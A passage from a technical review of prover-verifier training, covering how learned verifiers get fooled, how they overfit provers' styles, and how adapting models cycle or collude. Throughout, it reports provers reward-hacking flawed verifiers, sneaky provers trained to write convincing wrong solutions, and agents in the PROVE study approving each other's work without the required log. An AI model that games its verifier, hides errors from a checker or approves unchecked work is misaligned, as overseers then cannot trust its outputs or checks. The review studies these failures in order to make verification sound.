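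The original verifier, before fine-tuning, caused no such collapse, although bare symbols in place of answers fooled it 24% of the time in a test. The paper attributes the lack of collapse to the model in training being too weak to find this flaw. If so, a training run without a collapse is poor evidence that a verifier is sound. Rewards from a different verifier, which gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward throughout. That design doesn't always prevent exploitation, since provers still exploited Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers, which also gave scores directly.

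*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, also concludes that a systematic error does damage only if the model being trained can produce outputs that trigger it. When it can, the effect may be extreme. In one experiment, the judge was easily swayed by the opening words of an answer, and 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

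Most of these studies judge correctness with another model or a limited set of tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A model explains why a software gate allowed or blocked an action by citing the features that decided the outcome, such as the user's role. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model padded its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. The verifier's reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward for the same 150 steps raised it to 0.871.

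Random errors in identifying which features the model had cited only weakened the learning signal. Using a language model to identify them did no harm, but that is a much narrower task than judging a whole solution. The flawed verifier did harm in every replication, though the amount varied.

A stronger verifier may delay the decline beyond the range an experiment covers. In the toy experiments in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, the true reward of the program picked by a weak verifier peaked at around 512 candidates, then fell with more search. In a larger follow-up with a richer set of programs, the weak verifier's picks levelled off at a true reward of about 0.19, while a stronger verifier's picks were still improving at 4,096 candidates, where they reached 0.36. In both cases the verifier selected among random candidates, whereas a prover in training searches in a more directed way.

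## How the verifier overfits the provers it has seen

A verifier can score well by recognizing a prover's habits instead of checking its solutions. For example, if the sneaky prover tends to open with a particular phrase, the verifier can learn to give low scores to solutions that open that way.

### What knowing the author is worth

Suppose that 90% of the helpful prover's solutions are correct, 90% of the sneaky prover's are incorrect, and the verifier sees equal numbers of each. A verifier that judges solutions only by which prover wrote them, accepting every helpful solution and rejecting every sneaky one, will be right 90% of the time. If it is then tested only on solutions from the helpful prover, the one whose answers people would actually use, and half of them are correct, it will accept them all and be right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

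More generally, if the helpful prover is right with probability a and the sneaky prover with probability b, a verifier that knows only which prover wrote a solution can reach an accuracy of (1 + a − b)/2. Training raises a and lowers b, which makes any feature that identifies the author more useful to the verifier. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, roughly where the provers in the OpenAI study ended up, this accuracy is 75%.

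The pairwise loss, which trains the verifier only on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, has the same weakness. At the 90% rates, 82% of such pairs contain one helpful and one sneaky solution, and the helpful one is correct in 81 out of 82 of them. In the other 18%, both solutions come from the same prover, so knowing which prover wrote them doesn't help. If we ignore the penalty on large scores, a verifier that scores solutions only by which prover wrote them can cut its average loss on all these pairs from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.18. The verifier can therefore achieve about three quarters of the possible improvement without checking any maths.

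### The discriminator experiment

Kirchner and colleagues measured how quickly the helpful and sneaky roles diverged within a round. They took a checkpoint of the prover every 400 training steps. For each checkpoint, they trained a separate, very small discriminator model to predict which role had written a solution, using a small dataset balanced between the two.

The measure was ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the discriminator rates a random helpful solution as more likely to be helpful than a random sneaky one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

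Under the SRC reward, which puts convincingness first, the roles became easy to separate within a few steps in the early rounds. The AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round, but it stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round.

A plausible reason for the change is that when a verifier uses a distinctive style to identify the sneaky prover, the sneaky prover can get more reward by dropping that style. The first verifier has not been trained on outputs from either prover, so it does not penalize a distinctive sneaky style. The next verifier has been trained on outputs from both and may score that style low, in which case the next sneaky prover gets more reward by writing like the helpful one.

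The discriminator had to be small for the result to mean much. A model that could check the maths would separate the roles by correctness, and at the 90% rates it would reach an AUC of 0.9 even if the two styles were identical. In the last round, the discriminator could hardly tell the roles apart even though they were still aiming for opposite answers, which suggests that it could not check the maths.

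### The Correctness-Gated Convincingness reward

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first, the Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC) reward:

- V(x, z) if the solution suits the role (correct from the helpful prover, incorrect from the sneaky prover)
- V₀ otherwise

V₀ is a constant below practically all verifier scores, and they set it to −2. Applied to the four solutions to the problem about Mia's pens, the formula gives these rewards:

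| Solution | Correct? | V | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear working | yes | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2 |
| B, tidy but wrong | no | 1.2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| C, almost no working | yes | −0.4 | −0.4 | −2 |
| D, rambling | no | −0.8 | −2 | −0.8 |

The averages are −0.6 for the helpful role and −0.9 for the sneaky role, so C is slightly above average for the helpful prover and D for the sneaky prover, although the verifier finds neither convincing. Under the SRC reward, both were below average. With CGC, the helpful prover can therefore make progress just by getting the answer right, and the sneaky prover just by getting it wrong, before either learns to convince the verifier.

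The training runs are consistent with this account. The team ended each round when the sneaky prover's accuracy was below 5% and its incorrect solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, but its convincingness rose more slowly than under SRC. The number of steps it needed to meet both criteria fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5, whereas a steadily improving verifier should have made each new sneaky prover take more steps. The two roles stayed highly separable throughout.

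Kirchner and colleagues hypothesize that the two roles quickly settled into distinct styles, and that solutions written after that taught the verifier little about correctness. The verifier could achieve a low loss using surface statistics, so further examples did not make it harder to fool. They advise anyone designing such a game to check whether it encourages the roles to separate early.

CGC did worse than SRC, which is a little awkward for the theory because CGC satisfies the conditions of the equilibrium theorem, apart from the range of the scores, while SRC breaks them. But the theorem describes players that have already reached an equilibrium, and a tell affects whether training reaches one.

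The hypothesis is reasonable, but a comparison of two rewards can't establish it. The team reused for CGC a data mixture they had tuned for SRC, and they say CGC may have just needed better settings or more rounds. Separability could also be a result of the verifier's failure to improve, because a verifier that stalls for some other reason puts little pressure on the sneaky prover to change its style. A cleaner experiment would keep the reward fixed and have a third model rewrite every solution in the same style before it reaches the verifier. If the verifier then improved faster, the difference in style was probably what had slowed it.

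### Why high accuracy during training is weak evidence

Anil and colleagues warned in 2021 that a verifier's accuracy during training is a poor measure of how well it checks solutions, because the verifier may be recognizing features that reveal which prover wrote them. If the helpful prover is right 90% of the time and the sneaky prover is wrong 90% of the time, a verifier that only identifies the prover can reach 90% accuracy, which is higher than 88% on held-out problems.

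At a minimum, researchers should compare a verifier's accuracy with (1 + a − b)/2. A better test uses a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions from a single prover, as Kirchner and colleagues did in their best-of-n tests. Another is to freeze the verifier and train a prover against it, since that prover can learn whatever style the verifier scores highly.

*TraceForge* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. The project trained a critic to distinguish genuine reasoning traces from a generator's, and trained the generator to fool it. A critic smaller than the generator learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but "gave the generator nothing to learn from". The project concluded that a smaller model cannot judge a larger one. That seems too strong, since Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers improved over the rounds with a thousandth of the prover's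 compute. The *TraceForge* critic was also trained to identify who wrote a trace, so any shortcut that revealed the author was a correct solution to its task.

A verifier can also overfit the kinds of mistakes its provers make, even if the provers write in identical styles. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifiers with 15 models that wrote solutions. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weaker models tended to contain contradictions, which made the errors easy to spot, while stronger models carried an early mistake through consistently. A high rejection rate against one prover is therefore a poor guide to the rate against the next, more capable one.

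Deliberate mistakes may differ from honest ones too. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve language models review hardware designs written in code. On the same designs, they missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had written by accident, but only 9 of 504 that were planted by changing a single operation. One likely reason is that a planted bug stands out from otherwise correct code, while an accidental one is in code that a model generated to look right. A sneaky prover can hide a flaw much better than a random edit can, but it is still prompted to plant one, and a verifier that is good at finding planted flaws may be worse at finding the helpful prover's honest mistakes.

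The verifier's errors also change as the prover improves. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, concludes that a verifier's accuracy before the prover's training is a poor predictor of its robustness during that training.

### Style and length in other learned verifiers

Learned judges, such as reward models trained on human preferences, readily learn to detect who wrote a response. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset. Each pair of responses appeared in 20 of the subsets, so they could measure memorisation as the difference between how well the model ranked a pair when it had trained on that pair and when it had not.

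In one of the datasets, 21 different language models had written the responses, and the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model wrote which response. The reward models clearly favoured responses from certain models, mostly the ones that people also preferred. When people preferred the response from a less popular model, the reward models did moderately worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on unseen pairs. In effect, they had learned to score responses by which model wrote them and to memorise the exceptions. Their performance also dropped when the same model had written both responses, as one would expect if they relied heavily on authorship.

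*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found weaker effects in five widely used reward models. It measured whether a response was more typical of one language model than of others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 for particular language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. These effects are modest, but in ordinary preference data, which model wrote a response only loosely predicts its quality. In a prover-verifier game, the two prover roles have opposite aims, so which role wrote a response can predict its label far better.

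Length is another cue that a verifier can easily learn. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, studied verifiers that score each step of a maths solution. When they had a language model lengthen the steps without changing their meaning, the scores went up.

Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can leave it biased towards short ones. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong answer to a grade-school maths problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to about 480 words. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to discourage verbosity, tended to prefer the shorter wrong answer to the padded correct one.

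### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to choose a reward that keeps the two roles similar, as SRC seems to do in later rounds. But their styles can still diverge early on, and those solutions stay in the verifier's data. After four rounds of prover training, if each round contributes equally, a quarter of the solutions from trained provers come from the first round, where the styles are easiest to tell apart.

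A more direct way to keep the verifier from judging solutions by the role that wrote them is to balance correct and incorrect solutions within each role, helpful and sneaky, and preferably for each problem. Balancing the pool as a whole does not work, because in the 90% example the pool is already half correct and half incorrect. Kirchner and colleagues balanced the solutions from each earlier prover, yet they report that correctness in the verifier's data still correlated strongly with the role. Under the pairwise loss, the simplest method is to compare only solutions by the same role. A verifier that judged only by role would then score both solutions the same, so it would gain nothing from recognizing the role.

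Balancing discards many solutions. At the 90% rates, 100 helpful solutions contain only 10 incorrect ones, so a balanced set keeps 20 and discards 80. Balancing is impossible when a problem has only correct or only incorrect solutions. This was true of about a third of the problems in each round when Kirchner and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per test problem for their human study. The rare solutions may also be atypical. A correct solution from a sneaky prover is a failed attempt to be wrong, and it might have features that a verifier can learn to recognise.

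Strict filtering of labels can make this overfitting worse. *SPC* (2025) trains a critic against a sneaky generator that rewrites steps of correct solutions. To check the labels, it has a model complete each solution many times from the original step and from the altered one. It keeps the pair only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. The resulting labels are clean, but because every altered step that remains is wrong and every original step is right, a critic could label the pairs perfectly just by recognising the sneaky generator's text.

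Kim and Lee's translator design has the side effect of making a solution's source a weaker clue to whether it is correct. Their faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and isn't told when that is. With a solver that is right 57% of the time, 43% of the faithful translator's solutions are incorrect. If the sneaky translator is always wrong, a verifier that classified solutions only by their source would be about 79% accurate, compared with 95% for a helpful prover that is right 90% of the time. This advantage shrinks as the solver improves.

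Researchers can also remove a known cue from the verifier itself. Zheng and colleagues trained a step verifier so that its scores did not correlate with length. Alongside it, they trained a second network to learn the effect of length so they could subtract it. When the corrected verifier picked the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, average accuracy on two maths benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 61.5%. For two other models the gain was 1.1 points. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewords the training examples without changing their meaning and gives less weight to those where the rewording shifts the reward model's preference. This method can only help with cues that the rewording changes.

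Fein and colleagues found the direction in the reward model's activations that corresponds to length and removed it. On grade-school maths, the average correlation between length and reward among solutions to the same problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy when picking the best of 64 solutions rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. They concluded that sensitivity to a particular model's style is hard to remove this way because style is too entangled with content.

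A discriminator like Kirchner and colleagues' takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint. It would be more informative if it trained only on correct solutions from both roles, because it could not then use correctness to distinguish the roles. A rising AUC would be a sign that a tell was forming, though not that the verifier was using it. A low AUC is harder to interpret because the verifier is larger than the discriminator and may find a subtler tell.

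Even if no tell exists, the verifier may not be checking solutions. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found two verifiers that score each step of a solution and whose scores barely changed when a solution was reworded or padded, but each missed some kinds of bad logic. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model with the problem removed from its input. Picking the solution it scored highest out of 16 raised a maths model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5% with the problem included, and to 66.1% without it.

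A reward model can catch some errors this way, since a solution often restates the problem and may contradict itself. But it can't catch the error when a prover misreads the problem and then reasons correctly. Sneaky provers do misread problems. Kirchner and colleagues reproduce an incorrect solution, scored highly by the verifier, in which the prover translated the problem's words into the wrong equation.

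## What happens when both models adapt

A prover can learn to exploit a fixed verifier, and a verifier can overfit a fixed set of provers. When both models adapt, they can also cycle, with each undoing the other's last improvement, or settle on a convention that satisfies both training objectives without the verifier checking anything. Game theory identifies the good end points of this process but gives little help in reaching them.

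### What an equilibrium guarantees

Anil and colleagues analysed a game in which every problem has a yes-or-no answer. The prover sends one message, and the verifier outputs a probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the true answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the true answer is.

An equilibrium is a state that no player can gain by leaving. Whether an equilibrium of this game is also a complete and sound protocol depends on who chooses a strategy first. It is one if the verifier commits to a strategy v before seeing any problem, and chooses v with the prover's best reply p*(v) in mind:

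v* = argmin L(v, p*(v)), taken over all available v

where L is the verifier's loss. To see why, suppose the verifier gives some weight to a rule that a prover can fool, or that rejects every proof of some true claim. Its loss is then above zero. It could bring the loss down to zero by switching to a complete and sound rule, because the prover's best reply to such a rule is to send correct proofs. So the original state was not an equilibrium. The argument assumes that a complete and sound rule exists among those the verifier can use, and that this rule involves no randomness.

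The theorem of Kirchner and colleagues has the same form, with a helpful and a sneaky prover responding to the verifier. It assumes that the provers are unrestricted, that the reward always puts the role first, that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that, among solutions that suit the role, a higher verifier score earns a higher reward. The proof also assumes that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium, which requires the verifier to score correctly whatever the provers write in response. This is a strong assumption for a model that is small by design.

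### Other orders of play

Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play, which differ in who chooses first and when the players see the problem.

| Order | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier chooses before the prover and before seeing the problem (2 orders) | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both choose at once, then see the problem | yes | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
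| Prover chooses, then verifier, then both see the problem | no | no | the prover sends no information |
| Verifier sees the problem before choosing (4 orders) | no | no | the verifier needs no proof |

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck in a state that neither can improve alone. The prover gains nothing by sending informative messages to a verifier that ignores them, and the verifier gains nothing by reading uninformative messages.

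When the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. The verifier's best response to any prover strategy is to set its probability of "yes" to the true frequency of "yes" given the message. Averaged over messages, this probability equals the overall frequency of "yes", whatever the prover does. The prover's loss is −log of this probability. Because −log is convex, the average loss is lowest when the probability is the same after every message, which means the messages are uninformative. If half the answers are "yes", the prover's average loss is 0.69 with uninformative messages. With messages that reveal the answer, it is infinite, because the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero on half the problems.

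If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can pick the constant rule that gives the right answer to that problem, and so always be right without reading a proof.

The order also matters for learning. Anil and colleagues proved this for a toy task in which the verifier must guess a bit from the prover's message alone. The prover can send the true bit or one of several blank tokens, but never the wrong bit. If both players follow their own gradients and the verifier learns faster, the prover learns to send "1" whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier learns to accept only that message. If the prover's gradient also accounts for how the verifier will respond, the prover learns to send only blanks.

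The team took steps to keep the verifier from ignoring the prover. On the toy task, they updated the verifier five times for every prover update. On FindThePlus, which involves finding a coloured plus sign, they first trained the prover briefly to solve the task itself, so that its early messages would carry some information about the answer. Running this initial training to convergence made the results worse.

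### Limits of the single-message game

Hammond and Adam-Day showed that the theorem of Anil and colleagues covers a narrow class of problems. The theorem's verifier is complete and sound, so it never makes a mistake, and a protocol with no soundness error can handle only problems in NP, the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Protocols that exchange many messages and tolerate a small error can handle PSPACE, which most complexity theorists believe is much larger. The classical protocol for showing that a number is not a square modulo x relies on both interaction and error. The verifier sends a challenge based on a secret coin flip, and a prover making a false claim can pass by guessing the flip.

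The theorem no longer holds once the game allows errors. Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1. Every true claim is then more likely to pass than any false one, and repeating the protocol can widen the gap. They construct a game in which a valid protocol is not an equilibrium. They also use this game to argue that an equilibrium need not be valid, but this argument fails as printed because the prover would gain by deviating from the supposed equilibrium.

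A simpler game shows that minimizing average loss can produce a verifier that fails on rare cases, even though soundness has to hold in every case. Suppose that 98% of claims are false in an obvious way, 1% are false in a subtle way and 1% are true. The verifier can mix three rules: reject only obvious falsehoods, reject only subtle falsehoods, or reject everything. An equal mixture of the first two rules is valid, because it accepts every true claim and rejects each false one half the time. Its average loss is 0.69. The lowest possible average loss, 0.014, comes from an equal mixture of the first and third rules. This mixture always rejects obvious falsehoods, but it accepts true claims and subtle falsehoods equally often, so repeating the check cannot separate them.

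Hammond and Adam-Day therefore proposed a game in which the prover and verifier send each other messages and their losses depend on worst-case errors. Let W₁ be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and W₀ its highest error rate on any false one. The verifier minimises W₁ + W₀ and the prover minimises W₁ − W₀. If a valid protocol exists, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium of this game. This is close to true by definition, because the approximation admits pairs whose errors sum to less than 1. Estimating a worst case from a finite set of examples and finding the equilibrium remain practical problems.

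### Why alternating training can go in circles

Training the verifier first in each round looks like the verifier-first game, but it optimises something else. If the verifier trains only on the latest prover, pₖ, the next verifier is

vₖ₊₁ = argmin L(v, pₖ)

Ordinary training treats the prover's solutions as fixed data, so a weakness in the verifier doesn't add to its loss until a later round, after a prover has found it. In the equilibrium condition, p*(v) changes with v, so the verifier's loss includes any weakness that the next prover would find.

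In principle, the verifier's gradient could include a term for how the prover will respond. Computing this term exactly involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each of the prover's parameters, which is infeasible for a language model. Hammond and Adam-Day discuss approximations that need less computation, but did not use them in their experiments. Anil and colleagues also avoided the exact computation. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing only its own strategy, and then tested whether the verifier withstood further attack.

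A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the sneaky prover can make three kinds of error: an arithmetic slip, a misreading of the problem, or a missing step. The verifier is too small to learn to check for more than one of them, and in each round it trains only on the latest prover's solutions.

| Round | Errors in the verifier's training data | What the verifier learns to catch | Errors the next prover makes |
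|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic slips | arithmetic slips | misreadings |
| 2 | misreadings | misreadings | missing steps |
| 3 | missing steps | missing steps | arithmetic slips |
| 4 | arithmetic slips | arithmetic slips | misreadings |

In every round, the verifier catches all of the errors it trained on and none of the errors the next prover makes. If it were tested on equal numbers of the three kinds of error, it would catch a third of them in round 100, just as in round 1.

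This verifier does best if it commits to choosing one of the three checks at random for each solution. It then catches a third of errors, whichever kind the prover makes. But alternating training moves the verifier away from this strategy. Against a prover that makes only arithmetic slips, the random checker catches 33% of errors and the arithmetic checker catches 100%, so training favours the arithmetic checker, and the next prover learns to make errors of the other kinds.

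The verifier in this example can learn only one check, so no verifier here is both complete and sound. A larger verifier that could learn all three checks might still cycle if its training data contained only the latest kind of error, since nothing would teach it the other two. Kirchner and colleagues guard against this by keeping solutions from earlier provers in the data. Resetting the prover each round also changes the pattern, because a fresh prover will probably find the easiest error that the current verifier misses. The pair may then alternate between the two easiest kinds and never reach the third.

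In a pure cycle, provers should find each new weakness about as quickly as the last. In the main run of Kirchner and colleagues, the sneaky prover needed more steps in later rounds, so that run was not simply cycling. The evidence is less clear for their Correctness-Gated Convincingness reward, because the number of steps fell at first. Either cycling or a tell could produce that pattern. Anil and colleagues report that their FindThePlus verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they give results for the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. These results show that training can reach a good protocol, but not that it stays there.

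### Conventions that suit both models

Opposition between the models drives the cycle, but the helpful prover and the verifier also share an interest, which can cause a different failure. Both do better when the verifier gives the helpful prover's correct solutions high scores. Both therefore benefit from anything that helps the verifier recognise those solutions, even if it doesn't make them easier to check.

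Suppose the helpful prover writes "as required" slightly more often at the end of solutions it is likely to get right. The verifier learns to raise its score for the phrase, the higher score rewards the prover for using it, and the phrase becomes even more informative for the next verifier. A prover that used the phrase with wrong answers would then fool the verifier, but held-out problems would not reveal the verifier's reliance on the phrase, as with the private convention in FindThePlus.

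The sneaky prover is the main safeguard. If it learns to write "as required" after wrong answers, the phrase stops predicting correctness, and a verifier trained on those solutions will stop rewarding it. This works only if the sneaky prover can copy the signal, it trains long enough to do so, and its solutions go into the verifier's training data. The shared weights in Kirchner and colleagues' design probably help the sneaky prover copy the signal.

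### One model in both roles

The shared interest is strongest when a single model writes solutions and scores them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse", in which such a model approves almost everything it writes. Part of the cause is that the model as verifier has the same biases as the model as writer, so it tends to be overconfident about exactly the responses it finds easiest to produce. The other part lies in the objective. In simplified form, training maximises J(θ), the average score v_θ(z) over responses z drawn from π_θ, where θ stands for the shared weights. Its gradient has two terms:

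∇J = E[ v_θ(z) · ∇ log π_θ(z) ] + E[ ∇v_θ(z) ]

The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second raises the scores of responses the model already writes, and is absent when the verifier is a separate, frozen model. In *Soft-SVeRL*, naive training with shared weights lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, by roughly 19 points over 400 steps, leaving it well below where the model started.

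Correct labels for the verifier remove the most direct route to this collapse, but others remain. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. Test cases determined which programs were correct. The verifier gave each program in a pair a score v between 0 and 1, and its reward was the average over the pair of

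1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

where y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one.

The cut-off at 0.2 is meant to prevent the "safe bet" collapse, in which the verifier gives every program a score of about 0.5. With the cut-off, a score of 0.5 earns nothing. Without it, that score would always earn 0.5, while committing to 0 or 1 and being right 60% of the time would earn 0.6 on average. A verifier that could do better than chance would therefore still do best by committing, but the difference is small, and early in training a verifier may be close to chance.

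The other collapse Singh and colleagues describe, the "empty solution loop", involves both roles. If the verifier trains on pairs of two incorrect programs, the model can drift towards writing empty ones, which are trivial to judge. Two empty programs, each scored 0, earn the verifier the full reward of 1. The writer earns 0 for them, but on a problem it cannot solve, a serious attempt would also earn 0, so the writer's reward does little to stop the drift. They fixed this by training the verifier only on pairs containing at least one correct program. Empty programs then earn the verifier no reward unless the model also solves the problem. They did not measure how often or how quickly either collapse happens.

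With the two fixes, the jointly trained model's first attempts on three sets of programming problems were right 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more often than those of a model trained only to write programs. A verifier trained instead on programs collected from the original model before training began was worse than the jointly trained verifier at picking the best of 16 solutions on all three sets, so adapting to a partner's current output can help. But each verifier judged programs from its own model, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the kind of programs that model writes.

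### Agents that approve each other's work

In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the shared interest arises between two agents who check each other. In each of ten episodes, both agents complete a task, exchange messages and accept or reject the other's work. The rule allows them to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. A log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the messages can carry only about 1,000 in total, so the agents must reject the work to follow the rule.

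The feedback gives a verdict 10 points if it matches whether the work was actually correct, even if the verdict breaks the rule. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting without evidence earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting scores higher whenever p is above one half. Here p was about 0.87. Qwen3.6-27B, the model studied, followed the rule in the first episode, but over all ten episodes both agents accepted without the log 65.0% of the time.

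Penalising wrong acceptances doesn't solve this reliably. Suppose a verdict earns 1 if it matches the truth and −1 if it does not, with an extra penalty λ for accepting incorrect work. Accepting without evidence still pays more unless λ exceeds

(4p − 2) / (1 − p)

This is about 11 when p is 0.87, 36 when p is 0.95, and 196 when p is 0.99. The better the agents are at their tasks, the larger the penalty has to be.

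Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward that depends on whether they have received the full log. An agent with the log earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. An agent without it earns 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work was correct. The rate at which both agents accepted without the log fell to 1.0%, while success on the tasks barely changed (87.0% before, 86.5% after). When messages were long enough to carry the log, the agents still accepted 92.3% of the time after receiving it, about as often as before, so they had not simply learned to reject.

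Sharing weights has another drawback, which appeared when the team trained only the calls involved in checking and not those that solved the agent's own task. Task success after four updates was 80.8%, compared with 86.7% for the full method.

In the original drift, the agents' weights stayed fixed, and they changed their behaviour by writing notes to themselves after the feedback had marked a correct rejection as wrong. A verifier in training would have the same incentive. If 87% of its examples are correct solutions, it can be 87% accurate by accepting everything. Kirchner and colleagues balance correct and incorrect solutions in the verifier's data, which removes this particular reward for not checking.

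### A pair that did not learn

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both models in prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, the estimator gives each a probability of being true, and the prover picks one to break down further. A stronger model judges the last claim. The prover earns reward for exposing claims whose probabilities are badly wrong and for reaching correct conclusions. The estimator's loss is (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not.

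Both models began as copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters, and the task was to answer questions about long passages. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with the estimator trained in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better.

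In Guan and Hou's experiment, the prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, so it had hardly changed. They conclude that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that exploited the estimator should have earned more reward. In a sample debate after training, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5. A probability of 0.5 is a reasonable answer from a model that cannot tell whether a claim is true, because it limits the loss to 0.25.

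They argue that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale, but the study can't separate the two explanations because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the judge's labels were noisy. It does show that a pair can fail to reach a good equilibrium without cycling or colluding, because neither model gets a signal clear enough to learn from. They propose training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, freezing it while testing the prover, and only then letting both adapt, with many estimator updates for each prover update.

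### Runs that stayed stable

Kirchner and colleagues' main runs improved over several rounds without an obvious collapse, except with the smallest and largest verifiers. The dynamics were similar when the runs started from models without special training in maths. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for eight rounds on deciding whether a Python program met its specification. All their protocols did at least modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gain in accuracy, about 11%, came from the protocols based on their worst-case game.

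In the one collapse observed, the verifier accepted less and less often. This happened both when the verifier was trained alone and when it was trained in a two-prover debate, so it didn't require training a prover at the same time. In each round, the models were fine-tuned only on transcripts in which the verifier had judged correctly. A verifier that seldom accepts is mostly right when it rejects, so its training data fills up with rejections and it accepts even less in the next round. Replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in a gradually changing share of the transcripts greatly reduced the problem.

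The stable runs have a few things in common. The verifier learned from answers or test results that neither model could influence, whereas in naive self-verification the model's own approval was the reward. These labels were also fairly clean, unlike those in Guan and Hou's debates. The verifier was capable of at least part of the checking task, which matters because Kirchner and colleagues' training became unstable with their smallest verifier. Both teams also retrained from the original weights each round on data that included earlier rounds, so a habit could carry over to the next round only through the data.

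It is hard to say which of these matters most, because the studies differ in many ways at once. An explicit sneaky role does not seem essential for making a verifier harder to fool. In Kirchner and colleagues' iterative goodharting runs, the prover could have gained reward by settling on a convention with the verifier, yet later verifiers, trained on the true answers, were generally harder to fool. Independent labels may therefore do more to keep the two models from drifting than opposition between them does.

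## What is carried from one round to the next

Information from earlier rounds can reach later ones through the models' weights or training data. Kirchner and colleagues reset both models every round, so in their procedure it passes only through the verifier's training data. If that data came only from the latest prover, the verifier would not learn to resist the methods earlier provers used to fool it, and training could cycle through the same methods.

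### Training against past opponents

Suppose that the provers so far are p₀, p₁, …, pₖ. A general rule for training the next verifier is

vₖ₊₁ = argmin Σ wᵢ · L(v, pᵢ)

where L(v, pᵢ) is the verifier's loss on solutions by prover pᵢ, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Training on the latest prover alone is the special case w = (0, …, 0, 1).

George Brown proposed a different choice, called fictitious play, in 1951. Each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far, giving every past opponent the same weight, 1/(k + 1). In a two-player game with finitely many strategies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players' average behaviour converges to an equilibrium. It may not converge when the players are not strictly opposed, and in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play cycles forever. The sneaky prover and the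 verifier are roughly opposed, but the helpful prover and the verifier partly share an interest, so the convergence guarantee does not cover the whole prover-verifier game.

Even where the guarantee holds, only the average strategy converges, and the latest one may keep changing. For example, a verifier that can check for only one of three kinds of error at a time (arithmetic slips, misreadings or missing steps) still learns a single check each round, even if it trains on all past provers, and the next prover still evades that check. To benefit from the average, one would have to judge each solution with a verifier picked at random from all the rounds. A larger verifier offers a simpler solution, because it can learn all three checks once its training data contains all three kinds of error.

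In fictitious play, the prover also responds to the average of all past verifiers, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' prover trains only against the current one. In the example, their prover could keep alternating between slips and misreadings. A prover trained against all past verifiers would do better by leaving out steps, because none of those verifiers caught missing steps. The next verifier would then have missing steps in its training data.

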